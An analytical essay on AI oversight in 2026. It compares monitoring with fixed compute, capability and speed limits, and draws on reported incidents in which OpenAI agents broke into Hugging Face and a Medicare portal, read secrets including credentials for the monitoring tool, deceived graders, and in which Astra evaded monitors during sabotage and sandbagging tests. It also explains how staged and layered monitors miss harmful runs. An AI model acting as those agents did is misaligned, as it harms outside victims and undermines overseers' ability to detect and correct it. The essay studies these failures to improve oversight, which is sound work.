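In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to use published statistics. Instead it gained non-public access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Nobody would have listed this task as dangerous. A limit on hacking ability might have stopped the model earlier,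 but OpenAI could learn only from a record of the model's actions that it would break into a government computer to answer such a question.

Monitoring also lets a developer learn from failures. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. The agents had communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate throughout the run, but the rate of serious cases had risen sharply, which a limit on the total number of violations would have missed.

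A limit on compute or pretraining loss stops every run that reaches it, including harmless ones. Monitoring lets a developer be more selective. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time and let each resume once it was safe enough. A developer can also change its own rules without negotiating a new agreement. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it extended its monitoring from training and tests to all use of Astra with tools.

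This flexibility requires extra compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much compute as running it. If the supply of chips is fixed, a company can then do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the work it could do without monitoring. Over a year, that loss equals stopping the monitored work for about 61 days, far longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. But a steady loss is easier to plan for than a halt, which may come at an especially bad time.

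### The main forms of monitoring

Usage monitoring covers what customers ask for and what they receive. Automatic filters scan for signs of dangerous work, such as an attempt to make a weapon, and the developer can block the answer or close the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a milder response, in which Astra refuses more kinds of requests from users the company flagged as potentially high risk.

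Filters can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, according to The Record. A filter that checks only the request can't easily distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal planning one.

A second form of monitoring is reviewing agents' actions and the reasoning they write as they work. The main difficulty is volume. When OpenAI later searched its records for other incidents, it had to cover billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless runs would produce 100,000 false alarms per billion.

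OpenAI therefore monitors in stages. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which are slower and need more compute. The investigators examine the whole sequence of actions and whatever reasoning is available. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example, 1,000 would remain for people to check. They could also dismiss a real case, so reducing the staff's workload this way makes the system somewhat less sensitive.

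In a staged release, a developer limits who can use a model while still learning how the model behaves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* distinguishes access through an API, where the model stays on the developer's computers, from publishing the weights. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI first offered Astra to selected customers. A small first group limits the damage but may not reveal rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten million sessions after general release would produce about 100 cases.

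Incident reports add information from victims, users and other companies. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, while still assessing the effects on its customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. The company added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected some of its findings.

Once monitoring has found a problem, the developer can choose from a range of responses.

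| Response | What it affects | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check an action before it runs | One command | A second model reviews commands that need extra permissions and can block them |
| Apply stricter rules | One user | Astra refuses more requests from users flagged as high risk |
| End a run | One experiment | Staff who receive a severe alert can stop the experiment |
| Cut off access | Many experiments | On 20 July, OpenAI blocked outgoing network access from the affected research environment |
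| Shut down a model | All work with it | On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack |

### Hugging Face: early alerts and a late response

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. The responders traced it to a hacking evaluation but said the run didn't need to stop.

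On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they found. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* says that the company stopped the attack on its own, two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI looked into the activity more closely only after another internal alert on 19 July, and traced the attack to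 its own agents on 20 July. It told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The response to that last alert was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had altered the logs its monitors read, but models must not be able to reach the system that monitors them.

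In this case, detection worked better than judgment. OpenAI claims its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company is testing the system against an incident it has already studied closely, and its staff had also received alerts in June and early July.

OpenAI's new rule may matter more. Under it, staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The activity on 27 June was real, so if it had counted as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the attack.

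METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes most of the early warnings and all of OpenAI's response after the attack, which are the most useful evidence about whether its monitoring worked.

### Medicare: 84 days from access to notice

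The model entered the Medicare portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered the access only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review older runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the message the following afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials knew.

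Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account of the breach became public on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay but said the inquiry would ask why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The table gives the number of days since the access began in brackets.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
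|---|---|---|
| Access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| OpenAI knew its models were responsible | 20 July (9) | By 12 August (55) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (84) |
| The public learned that OpenAI was responsible | 21 July (10) | 24 September (98) |

Of the 84 days before Australia received notice, OpenAI took up to 55 to find the access and at least 29 to report it. Better detectors could shorten only the time taken to find it. The wait also didn't produce a reliable account. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, the company later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials.

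OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice of future breaches and a review of tests going back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

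Models improve while people wait. If a capability doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by about 60% in 84 days (2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6), but by only 5% in the nine days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after it had learned of the Medicare access but a week before it told Australia.

A long delay also requires a wider safety margin. In the earlier hacking example, a developer that noticed and stopped immediately could set its limit at 20 hours. If it took 84 days to notice and stop, the limit would have to fall to 20 / 1.61, or about 12 hours.

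For OpenAI, the 1.6-fold figure probably overstates the harm, because the company had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack. But until September, the Australian government didn't know that it needed to repair the portal or check its other systems for the same weakness.

### Can the harm be undone?

A delay matters less if people can repair the damage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, and it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could look for the copies and delete them, but Hugging Face can't make the code secret again if somebody else has seen it.

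The Medicare incident could have been much worse. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. If it had copied and published those records, apologizing and repairing the server would not have restored the patients' privacy.

Stolen model weights are the clearest case of harm a developer can't reverse. Whoever has the weights can run the model without usage monitoring, train it further to remove its refusals, and share copies. Every response in the earlier table depends on the developer still controlling the computers that run the model. A developer also gives up this control by publishing the weights.

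Sometimes a developer can slow such a harm enough for monitoring to catch it. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the fastest connection out of the building carries 100 megabytes per second. A thief would need about 5.6 hours to copy them, almost exactly as long as OpenAI took to begin stopping the evaluation after the alert on 19 July. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes per second, the theft would take about 56 hours, and staff who could react within an hour would have plenty of time. Monitoring would then be enough, but only because the developer had set a fixed limit on the speed of outgoing data.

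An irreversible harm may also have reversible early stages, such as agents' unauthorised access to the internet in May and their control of an internal service in early July. If such stages nearly always come first, staff can respond to them gradually, which they couldn't do with the final harm. But staff have to recognise these warning signs and treat them as serious, which OpenAI's staff did not do in time.

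### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, meaning it is harder for people or other systems to tell what Astra is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, as well as in the sandbagging test.

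Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It describes the rise as an improvement, but the rise is a drawback for monitoring because a model that can control what it writes can leave out what the monitor checks for.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. The model uses recurrent depth, passing information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. As a result, some of its reasoning never appears in natural language, which alarmed safety researchers. According to Fortune, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique and that the first press report had caused undue alarm. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

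Several facts make the decline less worrying. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid the monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But that result is less reassuring than it would have been for an earlier model, because a less effective monitor will also record less misconduct.

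One response is to use several layers of checks. Suppose one monitor reads the model's reasoning and catches 90% of harmful runs, while another examines its actions and catches 80%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of harmful runs. If the first monitor's rate falls to 50%, they miss 10%. The second monitor still catches most of what the first misses, but five times as many harmful runs get through. The true figure could be higher, because both monitors may miss the same subtle sabotage if it looks like ordinary work.

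OpenAI also wants ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity are a step in that direction, since they may pick up something the model leaves out of its text. It isn't yet clear that such detectors can replace readable reasoning. Pachocki's call for a successor to chain-of-thought monitors suggests he doesn't think one exists yet.

The third response, wider coverage, is best suited to the incidents of 2026. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools, including by customers. The agents in the Hugging Face case reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated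 graders, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had ample evidence. Wider coverage will help less with a future model that writes down little of what it is doing.

### Which risks suit gradual response?

Gradual response suits some risks much better than others. It works best when the first visible sign comes before serious harm and the developer can still act on it.

| Risk | What a developer can do after the first sign | Suited to gradual response? |
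|---|---|---|
| Scams and other common misuse of a hosted model | Block requests, close accounts and improve the filters | Yes |
| Agents exceeding their permissions inside a sealed test environment | End the run and repair the environment | Yes, if a serious alert leads to a pause by default |
| Agents breaking into outside organisations | Cut off access and warn the victim | Partly, because some of the damage may be permanent |
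| Theft or publication of model weights | Very little once a copy is out | No |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Close the account and alert the authorities, but not take back the information | No |
| A model that deliberately hides sabotage | Little, if the monitors never detect a first sign | No, unless auditing improves |

Monitoring suits common misuse, such as scams, because there are many small cases to learn from and a mistake in one is usually tolerable. A fixed limit would work poorly here, since nearly any useful model can help a scammer to some extent. But the first confirmed case of misuse for biological weapons could be a catastrophe, so a developer needs protections in place before it has evidence of such misuse.

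Break-ins by agents are the hardest to classify. The damage in 2026 was limited, and both victims could repair most of it. That was partly luck, because nobody had planned for the agents to enter those systems or chosen what they would find there. Monitoring is a reasonable main defence while agents are in a sealed environment, but once they can reach the internet, the developer no longer knows whether the next system they enter will hold public statistics or patient records.

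These classifications also depend on the pace of development. If capabilities doubled every two months instead of every four, they would grow 2.6-fold during an 84-day delay instead of 1.6-fold. Staff would have to find and fix problems faster to keep the same margin. But much of the Medicare delay came from people deciding what to say and whom to tell, and better software would do little to speed up those decisions.

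## Can the speed of development be limited?

All the limits discussed so far stop a developer from going past a certain level of compute, loss, capability or risk until it has met a condition. A developer could instead accept a limit on how fast its models improve. On Anthropic's capability index, for example, a level limit might forbid any score above 170, while a rate limit might allow a rise of at most 15 points a year. The rate limit would never stop development, but people would know roughly when to expect a score of 170 and could prepare for it.

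A level limit also works better if the rate of development stays predictable. In the earlier hacking example, a limit of 10 hours kept the model's true ability below the danger level of 40 hours only because ability doubled every four months. If AI assistants sped up research so that ability doubled every two months, the same limit would let true ability reach 80 hours before development stopped.

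### When AI speeds up its own development

Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new model, and its safety staff need 90 days to study one and adapt their monitoring. The staff can keep up. Now suppose that each model makes research 20% faster than the one before. The second model takes 100 days, the third 83 and the sixth 48. From the third model onward, a new one arrives before the staff have finished with the previous one, even though their own work has not slowed.

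*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that such an acceleration might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and older alignment techniques stop working. The staff would then have fewer than 90 days per model when they needed more.

People at Anthropic already review very little of what its agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. If the number of agents doubled and people still had time for only 50 transcripts a week, the share of the work they saw would halve.

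Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spend the time on alignment.

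### The waiting period

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to set a limit somewhere between the two.

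He proposes a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work could go ahead, because the rule covers only work on capabilities.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Mynavi News reports that models cleared for internal use may still do safety and security research during that time, and that the wait gives human researchers a chance to study the new model. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put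 ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

A waiting period lengthens the time between rounds of AI development. In a nuclear reactor, the small fraction of neutrons that the fuel releases seconds late has a similar effect on the chain reaction. Without those late neutrons, the power could rise too quickly for anyone to move the control rods, which absorb neutrons so that each round of fission sets off fewer reactions in the next. Operators can push the rods in until the chain reaction dies away. A waiting period gives people time to act, but it doesn't weaken the next round as control rods do, so somebody still needs the power to stop development.

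The wait does limit how many times a year a new model can help build the next. This can happen at most 26 times with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, and four times with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's recent pace falls between these figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A 60-day wait would have kept the July model out of most of the work on the next one, while a 14-day wait would have changed much less.

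Neither version limits how much better each model may be than the last, so a developer could comply by making fewer, larger steps.

### How much time would it buy?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer almost worthless. He supposes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would postpone that moment by 84 days, while the legal proposal would postpone it by 360 to 540 days.

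He calls this calculation optimistic, partly because six generations may be too many. He also assumes that no progress happens during the wait. In practice the company's previous model would carry on with the research, so the only loss is the extra speed the new model would have provided:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the new model would have made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.3 days. The table gives total delays for six generations, assuming each takes longer to develop than the wait lasts.

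| Waiting period | Delay if all progress stops | Delay if each new model would have doubled the speed of research | Delay if each would have made it 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

Häggström's 84 days is therefore a maximum, and the real delay could be as short as two weeks. But the formula also shows the best feature of a waiting period, which is that it delays development only a little when a new model hardly speeds up research and a lot when the model speeds it up greatly, without anyone having to measure the speedup first.

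### Slowing down in fog

Häggström's deeper objection is that slowing down is the wrong response to a danger nobody can locate. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand in front of them, and he argues that the driver has to stop. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, Häggström compared this to braking to 50 km/h, and after the second essay he changed the figure to 85.

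Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead can therefore stop in time from 50 km/h but not from 85. If the driver can see only one metre, all three speeds are reckless. For AI, the visible distance is how much warning tests and monitoring give before a model becomes dangerous. Today's tests can't reliably show that a model is well aligned, so the visible distance is short, and a delay of a few weeks seems much more like slowing to 85 km/h than to 50. Unlike the driver, researchers could also use the extra time to see further ahead by building better tests.

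In the essay that Häggström criticises, Amodei calls stopping neither feasible nor desirable. He also rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He believes that careful developers can find a safe way to proceed, while Häggström doubts that anyone can tell which way is safe.

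Amodei's reasons for not stopping don't explain why Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days when he recommends at least 60. Häggström says Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström himself favours stopping unilaterally. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying this, whatever its rivals do.

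The choice of 14 days is hard to defend even without going that far. If each model speeds up research by 20%, a 60-day wait sets Anthropic back 10 days per generation, which a company that has just postponed a training run by six weeks could probably accept. If each model doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days per generation, a serious handicap against rivals only months apart. But in that case self-improvement is already strong, and the case for the longer wait is much more urgent.

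### What would a speedometer measure?

Enforcing a waiting period only requires counting days, once people agree when it starts. A true rate limit requires a measure of how fast development is going, and an agency would need the same measure to decide whether 60 days is enough. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

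In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and reached AL5 in none of it.

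This index measures autonomy, not speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude finished all of that work instantly, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR put the overall speed-up at about 1.9 times, so much of the gain must come from work in which Claude assists people, as staff also told METR. Limiting the share of work that Claude leads could help keep people in charge of the research, but the research could still accelerate.

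Other indicators give very different results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's output more than doubled in all the economic models he tried.

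| Measure | Increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | One person's gain is not the whole company's |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Covers only part of the research |
| Output per researcher, as modelled by Kwa | More than 2 times | Assumes that the quality of code has not changed |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

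The capability index is the best of these for a speed limit, because it measures what the research produces. It is also closest to the doubling test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But its 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8 times, is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. METR's own judgment gives a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

A test of this kind also needs a normal pace for comparison. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% higher than METR assumed, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Somebody must also decide how much of the increase to attribute to AI, which METR roughly estimates at 80%. If the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the speed-up would be 1.72 rather than 1.9 under a rule that counted only AI's contribution.

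The choice of index also matters. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ on recent progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's because he thinks coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

Measuring speed also takes a long time. METR's investigation took 78 days, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in that time. The estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Including unreleased models raised it to 1.9, so a speed limit based on public models would take effect late.

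### The driver reads the speedometer

Anthropic defines these measures, collects the data and decides what the results mean. It built the automation index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. Its February argument that automated research posed little risk also relied heavily on non-public evidence, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes.

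People dispute whether Anthropic has crossed the doubling test's threshold. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra also thought it had after reading her METR colleagues' report. But Anthropic makes the final decision, and its own work would face stricter rules if it agreed.

Outside access helps to a limited extent. Anthropic cut from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. That danger is real, and it makes speed harder to verify in public than most other quantities. An inspector who could see everything but publish only the measured speed would avoid much of the problem. Anthropic moved in that direction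 in October, when it gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto their findings but can still require narrow redactions, and that model architecture remains off limits.

### New models, capability research and safety research

The waiting period avoids most of these measurement problems, but it depends on definitions that a developer could exploit.

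The waiting period applies to a model that advances the frontier, or in the legal version to one with "significantly greater capabilities". If "significantly" meant five points on a capability index, a company could release five updates of four points each and gain 20 points without waiting. To prevent this, the rule should compare each update with the last model that completed a waiting period. It should also cover unfinished versions, since Anthropic's 14 days begin only when training ends, and a half-trained model may already be a better researcher than its predecessor. Even with a tight definition, a company could still speed up research by running more copies of an old model.

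Capability research is harder to define because Anthropic's commitment refers to the research's purpose. An engineer might ask the new model to make Claude cheaper to run for customers. The same improvement would also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since a model in training produces huge numbers of attempts. The new model's answers to ordinary questions could also become training data for its successor. Rules about access would be easier to check than rules about purpose. For example, the company could deny the new model access to training code and data until the wait is over.

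The exemption for safety research has the attractive side effect that all the AI research the new model did during the waiting period would have to be on safety or security. By comparison, in a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research carried out by AI. But people also know least about the model during this period, and a badly aligned one could subtly damage the tools meant to control its successors.

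The exemption is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because some safety work also makes models more capable. Repairing a faulty training environment can make a model both more honest and better at its tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots much more useful. When Anthropic reports its compute, it classes work as capability work if it serves safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The same convention would suit the waiting period, and mixed projects would have to wait until it ends. This would delay some useful safety work by 14 days, or by as much as 90 under the proposed law.

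## Is it better to fix a limit in advance or to judge each case?

Any fixed rule, whether it limits loss or makes developers wait 60 days, will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm. A well-informed and impartial judge who looked at each model when it was ready would make fewer such mistakes. But the judge is usually the company that built the model, and it decides when it has the most to gain from going ahead.

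### Who gains and who bears the harm

Take a company that gains 10 from releasing a model. With probability p, the model causes a harm of 1,000. The company bears only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. The company expects to gain from the release as long as

10 > 0.05 × 1,000 × p,

so it goes ahead until the probability of harm reaches 20%. Society as a whole gains 20, because customers benefit too, but it bears all of the harm. It should stop when 1,000 × p reaches 20, which happens at a probability of 2%.

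| Probability of harm | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.5 | +10 |
| 2% | +9 | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | −80 |
| 20% | 0 | −180 |

When the probability of a catastrophe is between 2% and 20%, the company will go ahead although society would want it to stop, even if it estimates the risk honestly and correctly. Making it pay for more of the harm would lower its stopping point, but it would have to pay for half to bring that point down to 2%, and few companies could pay for half of a catastrophe. Competition widens the gap. If a delay would also lose the company 5 in sales to a rival, going ahead is worth 15 to it, and it continues until the probability reaches 30%.

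Koessler and colleagues give this gap as their main reason for wanting risk thresholds, which can tie a company's decisions to the harm that society cares about. They also point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder and helps ensure that somebody acts on a risk estimate. Their arguments concern limits on risk, but the point about hindsight also applies to limits on compute or capability.

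### Why people abandon good plans

Before training begins, the company could promise to stop at a 2% risk. The promise requires little of it at that point and may win the trust of customers, staff and regulators. If the finished model turns out to carry a 10% risk, the company still expects to gain 5 by releasing it, so it will break the promise unless the loss of trust would outweigh that gain.

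Even a government that wants only the best for society can get a worse result by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even when policymakers agree on their goal and know what their actions will do. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The prize committee's account of Kydland and Prescott's work (Nobel Prize, 2018) applies it to decisions such as setting tax rates.

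One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. They wouldn't believe a threat to leave the houses unprotected, so only a law against building keeps the plain empty.

A regulator that judges finished models could end up in the same position. Suppose a model is worth 20 to society. Its developer could build good safeguards during training at a cost of 4, leaving society with 16. If the developer doesn't, the regulator can still make the model safe by supervising its use closely, but this costs 12 and leaves society with 8. Once the model is finished, society gets 8 if the regulator approves it and nothing if the regulator blocks it, so the regulator approves it. A developer that expects this has no reason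 to spend the 4. If the law instead forbids anyone to finish training without the safeguards, and developers believe that the government will enforce it, society gets 16.

Someone who picks the best action today takes earlier decisions as given, and so ignores how other people's expectations of today's action influenced those decisions. Kydland and Prescott show that judging each case does as well as the best advance plan only if those expectations had no influence, or if their influence made no difference to the result. Their argument is therefore strong when developers plan around what they expect regulators to do, as any company about to pay for a large training run probably will, but weak when a danger surprises everybody.

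The same thing can happen with monetary policy. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expect. A government that sets policy afresh each year is tempted to create a little more inflation than expected. People learn to anticipate this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. Repeated exceptions to a safety limit would probably have a similar effect. Each might be justified when the regulator granted it, but developers would come to expect more.

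Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker departs from them. They also want changes to be slow except in emergencies, and suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules could take effect two years after Congress passes them. That delay would be much too long for AI. If a capability doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. A better version might delay only changes that loosen a limit and let stricter limits apply at once. Regulators could then respond quickly to bad news, but a developer close to the limit couldn't expect a looser one in time for its next model.

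### When a precise rule costs less

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is settled before anyone acts, from standards, which leave much to be decided afterwards. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP is a rule, and a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" training is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to use because people have to work out what the law will require of them, and a court or regulator later has to apply it to what they did.

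The better choice therefore depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose experts need 300 days to write a precise limit and 10 days to apply it to each model, while a general standard takes 50 days to write and 60 days to apply. Both take 350 days for five models (300 + 5 × 10 = 50 + 5 × 60), and the limit takes less time for six or more. If AI changes so fast that the experts must rewrite the limit every year, it saves work only if it covers more than five models a year. That seems likely for an industry-wide limit, as Anthropic alone finished training three models between July and October 2026. A decision that comes up only once, such as whether AI may ever run a whole research programme without people, is better suited to judgment at the time.

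Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely when they can find out cheaply whether a planned action is allowed. This matters for a training run because the developer commits most of the money before there is a finished model to judge. A standard also leaves more room for bargaining, since the developer knows its own costs and plans better than the regulator does.

A limit can be fixed in advance and still be detailed. Developers could agree on a rule with several measures, different values for different uses and an exemption for safety tests, though it would take longer to write and apply than a single number. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The common objection that a single number is too crude concerns only how detailed the limit is.

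### What laboratory games suggest about common limits

A common limit also requires rivals to cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the results of laboratory games about a similar problem in climate policy. Each player in a group has some money and decides how much to invest in imaginary cuts to emissions. If the group invests too little in total, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a catastrophic loss.

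Players can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of a threshold when they know exactly where it is. If they are unsure, coordination breaks down and catastrophe is almost certain, though they still cooperate more than they would with no threshold.

An invented version with five AI companies shows why uncertainty is so harmful. Each company has 10 to spend on safety and would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If they know that spending a total of 30 prevents it, each can spend 6. No company then gains by spending less, since it would save at most 6 and lose 20. They do have to trust one another, because no company can reach 30 alone.

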